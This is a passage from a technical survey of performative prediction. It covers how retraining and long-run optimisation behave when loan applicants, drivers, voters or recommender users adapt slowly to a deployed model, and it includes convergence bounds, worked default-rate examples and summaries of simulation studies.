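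The long-run loss leaves out the losses before the population reaches equilibrium. Suppose a bank with ε = 0.4 calculates that a prediction of 5 is optimal and deploys it at once, while the default rate is still 1%. The rate rises to 3.4%, 4.36% and 4.74%, and the squared errors add up to about 3.05 over all later quarters. With ordinary retraining from a prediction of 1, they total only 1.78, because the predictions rise along with the default rate. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out more generally that a model chosen for the equilibrium is the wrong one to use until the population gets there.

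How far apart can stable and optimal models be? If the loss changes by at most L_z per unit change of the data, Brown and colleagues prove that

‖θ_OPT − θ_S‖ ≤ 2L_zε/(γ(1 − ε)).

The proof first measures how much the long-run distribution depends on the model. Let d₁ and d₂ be the long-run distributions of θ₁ and θ₂. Neither changes when the population takes another step, so joint sensitivity gives W₁(d₁, d₂) ≤ εW₁(d₁, d₂) + ε‖θ₁ − θ₂‖. Moving the first term on the right to the left and dividing by 1 − ε leaves

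W₁(d₁, d₂) ≤ ε/(1 − ε) · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖.

Suppose the stable and optimal models are a distance r apart. On the stable model's long-run distribution, strong convexity makes the optimal model's loss at least γr²/2 higher than the stable model's. But the optimal model's loss on its own long-run distribution is no higher than the stable model's loss on the stable model's distribution. The optimal model's loss must therefore fall by at least γr²/2 between the stable model's distribution and its own. The two distributions differ by at most εr/(1 − ε), so the loss can fall by at most L_zεr/(1 − ε). Hence γr²/2 ≤ L_zεr/(1 − ε), which gives the bound r ≤ 2L_zε/(γ(1 − ε)).

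This is the memoryless bound, 2Lε/γ, with ε/(1 − ε) in place of ε. Memory makes the bound 1.67 times as large at ε = 0.4 and ten times as large at ε = 0.9, where it is probably too large to be informative about any real model.

### What waiting costs

If a bank keeps each model in place until the population settles, the resulting distribution depends only on that model and not on earlier ones. The distribution map is then d_θ, with sensitivity ε/(1 − ε), and everything known about D(θ) applies to it.

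One might hope that a patient bank could then cope with a stronger reaction. For the guarantee, at least, patience makes no difference. The old condition, applied to the new sensitivity, is

ε/(1 − ε) · β/γ < 1,

which rearranges to ε(1 + β/γ) < 1, the same condition as for retraining every round. In the example with ε = 0.6, a bank that waits for the default rate to settle before each refit predicts 1, 4, 8.5 and 15.25. It still diverges, though over a longer period.

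Waiting longer between retrainings does reduce the number needed. With ε = 0.4, a bank that retrains every w quarters multiplies its distance from the stable prediction by 2/3 + 0.4^w/3 at each retraining. Starting from a prediction of 1, it needs the following to come within 0.01 of the stable prediction, 5:

| Retraining interval | Retrainings | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Every quarter | 27 | 6¾ years |
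| Every second quarter | 19 | 9½ years |
| Every year | 16 | 16 years |

Even a bank that waited indefinitely between retrainings would need 15 of them, so most of the reduction in retrainings comes from the first extra quarter or two of waiting. Waiting takes longer in total because the bank spends many quarters bringing the population close to the long-run distribution of a model it is about to discard. When a bank retrains every quarter, the model and the population approach their resting point together.

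Brown and colleagues prove a general version of this for a procedure they call "delayed repeated risk minimization". Before each retraining, the bank redeploys the current model until the population has nearly settled. The procedure needs on the order of log²(1/δ) rounds to come within δ of the stable model, compared with log(1/δ) for retraining every round. Their proof also requires ε/(1 − ε) to be below γ/(2β), half the usual limit, because the population never quite settles. The bank also has to know ε to calculate how long to wait, which isn't necessary when it retrains every round.

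Even the fastest of these schedules may be too slow if each round takes a quarter or a year. Kehrenberg and colleagues write that they know of no solution for a learner that depends on real data from a slowly adapting population. A learner with a good simulation can run as many rounds as needed on a computer, but the result then depends on the simulation's accuracy.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) extends delayed retraining to policies that choose actions over time, such as a recommender system's policy when users slowly adapt to it. The analysis uses separate constants for how strongly the environment depends on its own past and on the current policy. Its bounds favour delayed retraining when the environment depends only weakly on the policy. The paper also introduces an algorithm that trains on samples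 from several rounds of deployment, including those that delayed retraining would discard. This algorithm needs fewer samples per round, and it converged faster than the alternatives in the paper's simulations.

### Groups that respond with different delays

In the default-rate example, memory amplifies a model's effect. Memory can also simply delay the effect, as in Brown and colleagues' population of k equal groups, which respond to successively older models. With three groups, the bank's retraining schedule determines how far apart the groups are.

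| Round | Groups 1, 2 and 3 respond to (retraining every round) | Groups 1, 2 and 3 respond to (retraining every third round) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | θ₁, none, none | θ₁, none, none |
| 2 | θ₂, θ₁, none | θ₁, θ₁, none |
| 3 | θ₃, θ₂, θ₁ | θ₁, θ₁, θ₁ |
| 4 | θ₄, θ₃, θ₂ | θ₂, θ₁, θ₁ |

A bank that retrains every third round always trains on a population that has fully responded to the current model. It therefore produces the same sequence of models as it would if the population had no memory, and that sequence converges if εβ/γ < 1, where ε is the sensitivity of each group's response.

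Retraining every round converges under the same condition, but the general theorem cannot show this. The transition map passes each group's distribution on to the next group unchanged, so two populations can be as far apart after a round as they were before it. The map is therefore not jointly sensitive for any ε below 1. Brown and colleagues use a different proof. The bank trains on a mixture of responses to its last k models, so the new model's distance from the stable one is at most εβ/γ times the average distance of those k models, and hence at most εβ/γ times the largest. After k rounds the bank has replaced all k models, and the largest distance is at most εβ/γ times what it was.

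In the default-rate example without the effect of past defaults, suppose each group's default rate is 1 + 0.6θ, where θ is the model the group responds to. A bank that retrains every round sets its next prediction to 1 plus 0.6 times the average of its last three predictions. Over time, each retraining multiplies the gap between the prediction and the stable value of 2.5 by about 0.78, so 48% of the gap remains after three rounds. If the bank retrains every third round instead, 60% of the gap remains after three rounds, but it has retrained only once.

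A population with ε = 0.6 can have a memory and still converge. Whether it does depends on how much a lasting change in the model eventually changes the data. With three groups, a prediction that stays one point higher adds 0.2 points to the overall default rate as each group responds, or 0.6 in total. If defaults cause further defaults, the same change adds 0.6 points in the first quarter, 0.36 in the second, 0.216 in the third, and so on, with the total approaching 1.5. A population with the same ε that moves a fixed fraction of the way towards D(θ) each round is like the three delayed groups, because its total response approaches 0.6 points.

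Individual people can also remember earlier models. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025), each person responds to a weighted average of past classifiers, with smaller weights on older ones. A discount factor sets how quickly the weights fall. When it is near 0, people respond only to the most recent classifier they know of, and when it is near 1, they weight all past classifiers about equally.

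### The credit simulation

Brown and colleagues tested both schedules in an extended version of the credit simulator from the original performative prediction paper. They made three copies of its 18,357 loan records, one for each group. A person lowers her predicted risk of default by changing each adjustable feature by ε times its weight in the scoring rule, so ε measures the strength of the response. The change always starts from the original record and never affects whether the person will default, so the delay between groups is the only form of memory. They ran each schedule for 300 rounds with ε set to 1, 25 and 75.

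For ε of 1 and 25, retraining every third round took fewer retrainings to converge than retraining every round. Retraining every round converged in fewer rounds at all three values of ε, as in the calculation above. A bank might therefore prefer to wait between retrainings if each one is expensive, but it should retrain every round if it wants to converge in fewer rounds.

Convergence may matter less than these comparisons suggest. At ε = 1 and ε = 25, accuracy was high with both schedules long before the models stopped changing, and it hardly differed between them. The schedule made a clear difference only at ε = 75, where accuracy improved much more slowly with retraining every third round.

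Brown and colleagues also used the simulation to measure how much the delay disadvantages the groups that learn late. They counted negative predictions, which applicants want because they mean the model considers them unlikely to default. Over the first ten rounds with ε = 25, when the bank retrained every round, the group that responded first received 2.37% more negative predictions than the group that responded last. The difference was 2.09% when the bank retrained every third round. After those ten rounds, the rates became equal.

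Because all three groups started as copies of the same records, the difference comes entirely from when people learned about the rule. Brown and colleagues had conjectured that waiting would be fairer, since it lets everyone catch up before the rule changes again, but they concluded that neither schedule had a clear advantage. The gap is small and temporary here, but a bank that kept changing its rule for other reasons would presumably keep recreating it. Results were similar in ten further runs with randomly resampled groups, except that retraining every round sometimes converged more slowly at ε = 75.

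### Following individuals instead of distributions

So far we have assumed that the bank observes the whole distribution. With finite samples, Brown and colleagues still guarantee that retraining gets close to a stable pair, but only if 2ε(1 + β/γ) < 1. The number of samples in their bound grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. For ten features and one outcome, halving the permitted error multiplies that number by 2¹¹, or 2,048.

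Li and Wai (2021), in *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation*, study a learner that needs only one data point per round. Their population follows a controlled Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and the deployed model. Suppose that under a bank's scoring rule, 10% of borrowers in good standing fall into arrears each quarter and 30% of those in arrears recover. If 60% are in good standing now, 66% will be next quarter and 69.6% the quarter after, and the share will approach 75%. A different rule would change the probabilities and the long-run share. Brown and colleagues would describe this population by its changing percentages, whereas Li and Wai describe the random sequence of individual records that the bank receives.

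After each record z_{k+1}, the learner takes a small step that improves its model on that record, and deploys the result:

θ_{k+1} = θ_k − η_{k+1}∇ℓ(θ_k; z_{k+1}).

Here η is the step size. The steps are biased because each record comes from a population that is still adjusting, rather than from the long-run distribution of θ_k. Li and Wai prove that the learner still converges to the stable model if εβ/γ < 1 and the steps shrink at a suitable rate. The expected squared distance to the stable model then falls in proportion to 1/k, the same rate as for independent records from the long-run distribution. As the steps get smaller, the model changes less between records, and the population has time to catch up. If the population adjusts more slowly, the constant in front of 1/k is larger, but the rate does not change.

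Li and Wai do not remove the stricter condition, because their ε measures the sensitivity of the long-run distribution, while the ε of Brown and colleagues limits a single transition. In the default-rate example with ε = 0.6 per quarter, the long-run sensitivity is 1.5, so Li and Wai's result does not cover it either. Li and Wai also assume that the transition probabilities change smoothly with the model, which a strict cutoff for loan approval could violate. Whether the result needs this assumption is an open problem.

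Li and Wai's main example is loan applicants who improve their records gradually. In each round, a random subset learns the current scoring rule, and each member takes one step towards the record that would serve them best. The bank then draws one applicant at random. Li and Wai simulated this with the same credit data, letting five applicants adjust per round. The learner approached the stable model at every speed of adjustment they tried, but somewhat more slowly when applicants took smaller steps.

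Slow change can even reduce the final error. In a second experiment, the learner estimated the mean of a noisy quantity, and each new observation was a weighted average of the previous observation and a fresh draw. The final error was smaller when the fresh draw had less weight. Averaging smooths out the noise, and to estimate a mean under squared loss, the learner only needs observations with the right long-run average. For other losses, a change in the spread of the data could shift the answer.

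### The assumption of a fixed transition map

All of these guarantees depend on a transition map that stays the same. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a clear way to verify the existence of such a map in practice, "let alone its sensitivity". They advise reading their theorems as conditional statements that retraining is sensible if the population does not react too strongly to its history or to the model.

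A transition map is harder to test for than a distribution map D(θ). A bank could test for a distribution map by deploying an old model again and checking whether the old data return. To test for a transition map, it would also have to bring the population back to the same distribution, which it can hardly arrange. Even then, if the data differed, the bank could not be sure that the map had changed, because the description of the state may have left something out. In the example with three groups, predicting the next distribution requires knowing each group's distribution as well as the overall one, and a bank's records may not contain that information.

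Some models avoid part of this problem by making the state small. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* keeps the distribution within each group fixed, so a modeller with four groups only has to learn how four shares respond to four accuracies. This is far easier than learning how a whole distribution responds to every parameter. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* instead allows the data to depend on past models in any way, but achieves only a weaker kind of stability.

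## Choosing models for the long run when the population adjusts slowly

Slow populations are easier to plan for when their adjustment follows a simple pattern. In geometric decay, a fixed share δ of the population responds to the current model in each round, and the rest of the distribution stays as it was:

d_t = (1 − δ)d_{t−1} + δD(θ_t).

After n rounds with the same model, the share of the distribution that predates that model is (1 − δ)ⁿ. With δ = 0.2, this share falls below 5% only after 14 rounds, which is three and a half years for a bank with quarterly rounds.

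Like the delayed groups in the previous section, this kind of memory doesn't stop retraining from converging. The past enters with strength 1 − δ and the model with strength δε, so the condition a + bβ/γ < 1 becomes 1 − δ + δεβ/γ < 1, which simplifies to εβ/γ < 1. The memory does slow retraining, though. In the default-rate example with ε = 0.6 and no chain of defaults, the gap to the stable prediction shrinks by 8% per round instead of 40%, so a bank needs 28 rounds instead of 5 to close 90% of the gap.

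Finding the optimal model is harder, because a new model's early results mostly reflect the population left by its predecessor. Suppose the forecaster in the biased-coin example switches from the stable model, with a risk of 0.179, to the optimal one, with a risk of 0.170, and the coin adjusts with δ = 0.2. The loss is 0.191 in the first round and does not drop below 0.179 until the fifth. Only after eleven rounds is the total loss since the switch lower than it would have been with the stable model. A forecaster who tried the optimal model for only four rounds would therefore have good reason to switch back.

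### Holding each model in place

In *Decision-Dependent Risk Minimization in Geometrically Decaying Dynamic Environments*, Ray, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022) find the optimal model by working in epochs. In each epoch, the learner keeps a model in place for several rounds, then takes one step towards a better model. The paper gives two versions of this method, which differ in what the learner knows.

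In the version that uses gradients, the learner knows how the data move with the model. The data have the form z = ζ + Aθ, where ζ is random and independent of the model, and A is a known matrix. The gradient of the long-run loss is then the expected value of

∇_θ ℓ(z; θ) + Aᵀ∇_z ℓ(z; θ).

The left term measures how the loss changes when the model changes but the data stay fixed, and ordinary retraining uses only this term. The right term adds the effect of the data changing in response to the model.

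In the other version, the learner sees only the loss of each model it deploys. It shifts the parameters a little in a random direction, waits for the epoch to end, and multiplies that direction by the observed loss to estimate the slope of the loss. A single estimate is extremely noisy, but the average over many random directions points along the slope.

Let a be the expected squared distance from the optimum that the learner will accept. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of rounds needed is proportional to 1/a for the gradient version and to p²/a² for the version that uses only losses, where p is the number of parameters. Halving the distance itself therefore takes 4 times as many rounds with gradients and 16 times as many without. Both rates match the known ones for a population that responds at once. Waiting for the population to adjust adds only a logarithmic factor because the old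 share of the population shrinks exponentially during an epoch.

To set the length of an epoch, the learner must know δ and several constants of the problem. The long-run loss must also be strongly convex, which Ray and colleagues ensure with two conditions. The first is that ε stays below γ/(2β), half the limit for retraining. The second, mixture dominance, applies to any model that lies between two others. Any fixed model's expected loss on the data this intermediate model produces must be no higher than its expected loss on a mixture of the data the two outer models produce. This holds when the data have the form z = ζ + Aθ and the loss is convex in the data.

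Their main experiment uses data from SFpark, a pilot project in San Francisco that adjusted parking prices to keep between 60% and 80% of spaces occupied. They estimated that raising the price by a dollar an hour on one block near Fisherman's Wharf eventually lowers occupancy by about 16 percentage points, and that 95.9% of the old pattern carries over from one week to the next. At that rate, 72% of the old pattern remains after eight weeks, roughly the interval at which SFpark changed its prices, and it takes 72 weeks for that share to fall below 5%.

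No city would wait that long between price changes, so Ray and colleagues used practical epoch lengths instead of those in their theorems. In simulation, both versions got close to the optimal price on that block with eight-week epochs. The version that receives only losses did better with shorter epochs, since it needs many random directions to average out the noise.

The simulated drivers are less reliable than the algorithms. Ray and colleagues estimated the effect of price on each block by drawing a line through its occupancy and price at the beginning and end of the pilot, which attributes the whole change in occupancy to price. On one block of Hawthorne Street, the estimate implies that higher prices attract more cars. More likely, demand grew for some other reason while the price was rising.

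### Working out the long run from short-run changes

A learner who knows δ can in principle forecast the long-run result without waiting for the population to settle. Suppose a bank's default rate is 1% and a new model moves it to 1.3% in the first round. With δ = 0.2, the fifth of the population that has responded must have a default rate of (1.3 − 0.8 × 1)/0.2 = 2.5%, which the whole population will eventually reach. But dividing by 0.2 also magnifies sampling error. If the bank draws independent samples of equal size in both rounds, the standard error of this forecast is 6.4 times that of a default rate measured directly.

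Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, extend this idea to populations whose rule of adjustment the learner doesn't know. They assume that a list of numbers μ, such as the average of each feature, describes the distribution completely, and that it changes according to

μ_t = m(θ_t, μ_{t−1}).

If the learner keeps θ in place, μ settles at a value μ* that satisfies μ* = m(θ, μ*). Differentiating both sides with respect to θ and solving gives

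dμ*/dθ = (I − ∂m/∂μ)⁻¹ ∂m/∂θ.

The right-hand side contains only short-run effects, which the learner can estimate from consecutive rounds. For the default rate 1 + 0.4d + 0.4θ from the previous section, both short-run effects are 0.4, so raising the prediction by one point raises the default rate by 0.4/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 0.67 points in the long run. Under geometric decay with δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.6, the short-run effects are 0.8 for the past and 0.12 for the model, so the long-run effect is 0.12/(1 − 0.8) = 0.6.

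Their algorithm, Stateful PerfGD, compares the latest round with earlier ones and estimates the two sets of short-run effects from the differences. It converts them into long-run effects with the formula, takes a gradient step on the long-run loss, and deploys the result immediately. The theoretical version adds a little random noise to every step, because a learner that always moves in the same direction learns nothing about the effects of moving in other directions.

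With ten model parameters and ten summary numbers, the algorithm still needs at least 20 earlier rounds to fit all the effects, which would take five years for a bank that redeploys quarterly. A slow population also makes the formula sensitive to estimation errors. If the learner in the geometric example estimates the effect of the past at 0.85 instead of 0.8, the formula gives a long-run effect of 0.8 instead of 0.6.

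The guarantee is correspondingly weak. After T deployments, the smallest squared gradient of the long-run loss so far is on the order of T^(−1/5), plus a term that depends on how accurately the learner can measure μ. Halving the first term takes 32 times as many deployments. A small gradient also means only that the model is near a flat point of the loss, which may not be the optimum if the loss isn't convex.

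The simulations went much better than this rate suggests. In one, an earlier model's influence on the population took 64 rounds to fall by 99%. Izzo and colleagues allowed only 50 deployments, and the algorithm still came close to the optimum. In another, spammers incur one cost for changing their current message and another for straying from what they originally wanted to send. With quadratic costs, each spammer's best choice is to move a fixed fraction of the way to a final message, so the average message follows the geometric decay rule. The algorithm found the optimal spam filter in six deployments, while gradient steps that ignore the spammers' reaction settled on a stable filter with a loss about 10% higher.

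### Anticipating the population's response

He, Bolognani and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-Dependent Stochastic Optimization*, track individuals instead of summary numbers. Each person's state p, such as a political opinion, depends on their previous state, the current decision and a personal trait that never changes. If the decision stays fixed, each person's state settles toward a steady state. The learner needs to know the sensitivity of that steady state, which is how far a small change in the decision would eventually move it.

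In each round, the algorithm samples the current population and takes a step with the same two parts as the gradient of Ray and colleagues. One part improves the decision for the current data, and the other uses the sensitivity to anticipate how the data will change. The algorithm then updates the decision immediately, without holding it fixed for an epoch.

As in Li and Wai's method, small steps keep the population close to its steady state. Under geometric decay, let V_t be the Wasserstein distance between the current distribution d_t and D(θ_t). Then

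V_t ≤ (1 − δ)(V_{t−1} + ε‖θ_t − θ_{t−1}‖).

Every round removes a fraction δ of the lag, and every change of model adds some. With δ = 0.2, if the learner moves its model by s per round, the lag is eventually at most 4εs, so halving the step halves this bound. He et al. prove an inequality of the same form for a broad class of nonlinear dynamics. Their algorithm uses a step size proportional to 1/√T for a run of T rounds, and the average squared gradient then also falls in proportion to 1/√T. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent has the same rate on a nonconvex problem where the data don't react to the model.

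Their result requires the dynamics to contract, meaning that two people with the same trait but different states become more alike under the same decision. This rules out populations with several possible resting points. The loss must also be smooth, but it need not be convex.

| Method | What it needs to know about the response | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues, with gradients | δ, and the matrix A | Squared distance a from the optimum in about 1/a rounds |
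| Ray and colleagues, losses only | δ | Squared distance a from the optimum in about p²/a² rounds |
| Izzo and colleagues | Which summary numbers describe the data | Squared gradient of order T^(−1/5), plus measurement error |
| He and colleagues | The steady-state sensitivity | Average squared gradient of order T^(−1/2) |

The rate in the last row is better partly because the learner is assumed to know the sensitivity. He and colleagues argue that a learner can often estimate it from data, but they leave the effect of estimation errors to future work.

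In one case study, a political party chooses a position to please 1,000 simulated voters, whose opinions have 20 dimensions. Voters who lean towards the party's position move closer to it, while those who lean away move further off. A party that ignores this effect drifts towards the current average opinion. The new algorithm takes into account whom a position will attract or repel. A conventional solver with full knowledge of the voters computed a benchmark, and the new algorithm ended closer to it than either a party that updated every round without anticipation or one that updated every fifth round.

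The advantage was smaller when voters' original opinions had little influence on their later ones. In that setting, all three methods brought most voters' opinion vectors to within an angle of about 25 degrees of the party's position. The party that updated every fifth round also left the voters split into two clusters.

In the other case study, a recommender sets prices for 100 items, and the user gradually shifts towards cheaper ones. The recommender is meant to earn high revenue while keeping some diversity in what the user chooses. If it doesn't anticipate the shift, it keeps raising the price of whatever the user currently buys and settles well short of the benchmark. Updating every fifth round reduces the computation but doesn't fix this, because the recommender still doesn't account for how the user's choices will change. The algorithm that anticipates the shift comes much closer to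 the benchmark.

In both case studies, the algorithm computed the sensitivity from the formula used in the simulation, including its true coefficients. The comparisons therefore show how much anticipation helps a learner that already knows how the population responds, but not how well it works when the sensitivity has to be learned from data.

### The distribution as a state

So far the goal has been to find a single model to keep forever. He et al. defend this goal on the grounds that the average loss approaches the steady-state loss over a long enough horizon. For a bank whose applicants need years to adjust, that horizon may be too long to be much use, and the bank could do better by choosing each model according to the population it currently faces.

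Suppose next quarter's default rate, in percent, is 1 + 0.4d + 0.4θ, where d is the current rate and θ is the bank's prediction. Starting from a default rate of 1%, the total squared error is 3.05 for the long-run optimum and 1.78 for ordinary retraining. A bank that knows the formula can do better by solving for the prediction that will be correct next quarter, θ = (1 + 0.4d)/0.6. It predicts 2.33%, then 3.22%, 3.81% and so on towards 5%, and its total error is zero. No fixed model can achieve this, because the correct prediction depends on the current default rate.

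In general, this is a Markov decision process whose state is the whole distribution. The bank observes d, chooses a model θ, and moves to the new distribution d′ = Tr(d; θ). If it values each future round at a fraction ρ of the one before, the lowest total loss it can achieve from d satisfies

V(d) = min over θ of { E[ℓ(z; θ)] + ρV(d′) }, where z follows d′.

The first term is the loss in this round, and the second is the value of the population that results from deploying the model. A solution is a policy, which assigns a model to every possible distribution.

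Choosing models for the long run is hard because there are so many possible distributions. If a population consists of four groups and the bank records their shares in whole percentages, there are 176,851 possible states, which a computer can handle easily. With ten groups there are about 4.3 trillion, and with ten numerical features there are infinitely many possible distributions. The bank also observes only one history, and unless similar populations respond in similar ways, it can't use what it learns in one state to predict what will happen in another. Izzo and colleagues aim only to find the best fixed model, and they call even that intractable for a fully general transition map.

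Control theorists study a related problem called mean-field control. They describe the population with an equation solved forward in time, and the value of each individual's state with another solved backward. The classical methods require full knowledge of the population's dynamics and restrictive assumptions, as He and colleagues point out.

### Summarising the population

The problem becomes manageable if a few numbers can summarize the distribution. Together with the model, these numbers must predict their own next values and determine the loss. In the default-rate example, the default rate meets both requirements.

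Izzo and colleagues also propose summarising the model. Most people react to their credit score, not the parameters behind it, so a learner may only need to know how the population responds to the score. In a simulation where the response depended on a single number, a version of their algorithm that used this fact converged faster and more accurately.

*Evolutionary Prediction Games* simplifies the state the most, since only the groups' shares of the population can change. It uses evolutionary game theory, treating the model's accuracy on a group as that group's fitness. In one standard version, replicator dynamics, each group's share grows in proportion to its fitness.

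Suppose two groups start at equal size, and a fixed model is right 90% of the time for the first and 80% for the second. The ratio of the first group's size to the second's grows by a factor of 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 per round. The first group makes up 76% of users after ten rounds and 95% after 25. By then, overall accuracy has risen from 85% to 89.5%, although nobody gets better predictions than before.

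*Evolutionary Prediction Games* proves this in general. Under a fixed model, overall accuracy never ends up lower than it began, and the group with the highest accuracy eventually takes over. The model's long-run accuracy is therefore its accuracy on that group. Judging models by their long-run loss thus favours the model that serves some single group best, and leaves out everyone the model drives away. A company that wants to keep its users would have to add a penalty for losing them to its objective. Izzo and colleagues similarly worry that long-run optimisation rewards models for making people easy to classify, whether or not this is good for them.

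Retraining on the remaining users can change the outcome. A learner with unlimited data and computing power can always find the most accurate classifier of its type. Several groups may then coexist in equilibrium, but a small disturbance tips the population towards one of them. With limited data or imperfect training, as is normal, the equilibrium can become stable. All the groups that survive in such a stable equilibrium receive equally accurate predictions, so an auditor who finds equal accuracy should also check whether other groups have already left.

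### Replaying outside events

Another way to simplify the state is to separate what the policy affects from what it doesn't. A bank's decisions affect its applicants' debts, but usually not the business cycle. Let x be the part that the policy affects and w the exogenous part. The split holds if the next w depends only on earlier values of w, and the next x is a known function of the current x, the deployed model and w.

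The bank can then reuse its recorded values of w to test other policies, because the choice of policy doesn't affect the probability of any sequence of outside events. It can run a different policy through the known rule with a recorded sequence and compute what would have happened. Averaging the results over many recorded sequences gives an unbiased estimate of that policy's expected loss. Testing every policy on the same recessions also makes comparisons between them more precise.

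In the default-rate example with a varying baseline w_t, the default rate is d_t = w_t + 0.4d_{t−1} + 0.4θ_t, where θ_t is the bank's prediction. The default rate and the prediction both start at 5. A recession raises the baseline from 1 to 2 for two quarters, and the bank retrains every quarter. Afterwards, the bank calculates each baseline from its records as w_t = d_t − 0.4d_{t−1} − 0.4θ_t and asks what would have happened if it had kept predicting 5.

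| Quarter | Baseline | Recorded default rate, with retraining | Replayed default rate, prediction kept at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 6.80 | 6.40 |
| 3 | 1 | 6.44 | 5.56 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.15 | 5.22 |

The squared errors add up to 1.85 with retraining and 3.32 without, so retraining gives more accurate predictions, although it also causes more defaults. If the bank had compared the fixed prediction with the recorded default rates, it would have got a total error of 7.64, more than twice the correct 3.32, because the recorded rates, unlike the baselines, already include the effect of the retrained models.

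In *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen use the split to make learning faster. If the reward is the sum of a part that depends only on outside events and a part that the learner can influence, the learner can drop the outside part without changing which policy is best. Without this step, a bank whose profits swing with the economy would need a lot of data to detect the small effects of its own policy. They also give algorithms for finding the exogenous variables when they aren't labelled in advance.

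*Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (2023), by Sinclair and colleagues, relies on replay more directly. Given a complete record of outside events, an optimiser can compute the best decisions in hindsight, and the learner uses these as training signals. One application is assigning virtual machines to servers in a cloud data centre, where customers' requests hardly depend on which server runs them. In simulations with real request data, the method outperformed both specialised rules of thumb and standard reinforcement learning. Its weakness is that a plan based on the whole record can use information that nobody has in advance. The method should therefore work best when the right decision now depends little on later surprises.

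The split fails if the policy influences w. A small lender can treat house prices as given, but a lender that finances a third of all mortgages can't. The split also fails if the policy determines which outside events the bank records. A bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so it can't replay their cases under a more generous rule.

A wrong rule for x causes a less visible failure. Suppose the default rate responds to the prediction with strength 0.5, but the bank assumes 0.4. The baselines it recovers then contain an extra 0.1θ, which it mistakes for an outside influence. When the bank replays them under a policy with lower predictions, this extra term stays at its old value, so the policy looks worse than it is. Replay is safest when the rule is known by construction, as with the capacity of a server. For loan applicants, its accuracy is limited by the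 bank's model of how they react.

### Performative reinforcement learning

Some deployed systems already choose sequences of actions. A recommender, for example, decides what to show a user over a whole session. The session can be described by a Markov decision process, which changes once users get to know the system. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, assume that deploying a policy π immediately produces the rewards r_π and transition probabilities P_π, just as deploying a model produces D(θ). Performative stability and optimality carry over from models to policies, with total reward in place of loss.

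The stable policy and the best policy can differ even with a single state. Suppose a recommender shows item A with probability θ and item B otherwise, and the rewards are ½ − εθ for A and ½ + εθ for B. Whenever θ is above zero, B has the higher reward, so retraining moves towards B. The stable policy shows only B and averages ½ per step. Showing A a quarter of the time raises the average to ½ + ε/8, because showing A occasionally increases the reward for B.

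Retraining is further complicated here because changing the transition probabilities also changes the set of achievable behaviours. Mandal and colleagues describe a policy by its occupancy measure q(s, a), the expected discounted number of times it takes action a in state s. Finding the best policy for a given environment is then a linear programme, whose solution can jump when the environment changes slightly. They therefore subtract a penalty (λ/2)‖q‖² from the reward, which makes the solution change smoothly.

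If rewards and transitions change by at most ε_r and ε_p per unit change of q, repeated retraining converges to a stable policy of the penalised problem, provided that

λ > 12S^(3/2)(2ε_r + 5Sε_p)/(1 − ρ)⁴,

where S is the number of states and ρ the discount factor. For any sensitivity, then, a large enough penalty guarantees convergence. But the penalty also pushes the policy towards spreading its visits evenly, whatever the rewards. With ten states, four actions, ρ = 0.9 and sensitivities of only 0.001, λ has to exceed about 197,000. The penalty is then at least 240,000, while the total reward can't exceed 10 if each reward is at most 1. A policy that satisfies the theorem in this case practically ignores the rewards.

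Much smaller penalties work in practice. Mandal and colleagues simulated a grid in which one agent steers towards a goal and others can override its moves. With λ = 1, retraining converged when the other agents responded smoothly to the first agent's policy, but not when they responded very abruptly. When the smoothness of their response was held fixed, retraining converged only if λ was large enough.

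Rank and colleagues drop the assumption that the environment changes immediately. Their algorithm, mixed delayed repeated retraining, keeps a policy in place for k rounds and then retrains on samples from all of them, with more from later rounds because those are closer to the long-run environment. The number of samples grows by a factor v per round, so the share from round g is

(v − 1)v^(g−1)/(v^k − 1).

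For k = 3 and v = 2, the shares are 14%, 29% and 57%. The new policy solves the same penalised problem as before, with the pooled samples in place of the true rewards and transitions.

The guarantee requires v > 1/ε, where ε < 1 now measures only how strongly the environment depends on its own past. The environment's distance from its long-run form is multiplied by ε each round, so this condition makes the sample sizes grow faster than the distance shrinks, and the latest rounds dominate the error. If k and the penalty are also large enough, the policy comes within any chosen distance of the stable one with high probability, and the number of retrainings needed grows only logarithmically as the chosen distance shrinks.

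The benefit is largest for slow environments. For large k, the number of samples required per round approaches (v − 1)/v times the number required by delayed retraining, which uses only the last round of each period. With ε = 0.9, the learner can choose v = 1.2, so each round needs only about a sixth as many samples.

Rank and colleagues' experiments used a similar grid with one other agent, which moved a fraction w of the way towards its new response each round. Over 20 trials with k = 3 and v = 1.1, the mixed method settled faster than both retraining every round and ordinary delayed retraining, whether w was 0.15 or 0.5. Changing k to 5 or 10, or raising v to as much as 1.8, made little difference.

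It also did best at w = 0.95, where the environment has almost no memory and old samples should be of little use for correcting the delay. Rank and colleagues suspect that using more samples per retraining reduced noise by more than the outdated samples increased bias. Some of the advantage at lower w may have the same cause. They measured convergence as the distance to the average of the last ten policies in the same run, which shows how quickly a method settles but not how good the resulting policy is. As a check, they compared the rewards the three methods reached, which were close.

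All of these bounds grow quickly with the number of states, which makes them useless for a recommender with millions of states. Mandal and Radanović (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, replace the number of states with the number of features, assuming that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features of each state and action. Retraining again converges to a stable policy of a penalised problem, but if the transition probabilities react too strongly to the policy, the guarantee now fails however large the penalty weight λ is. They also assume that the environment responds immediately to each policy, so the result doesn't cover the gradual shifts that Rank and colleagues study.

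## Change that comes from outside the learner's control

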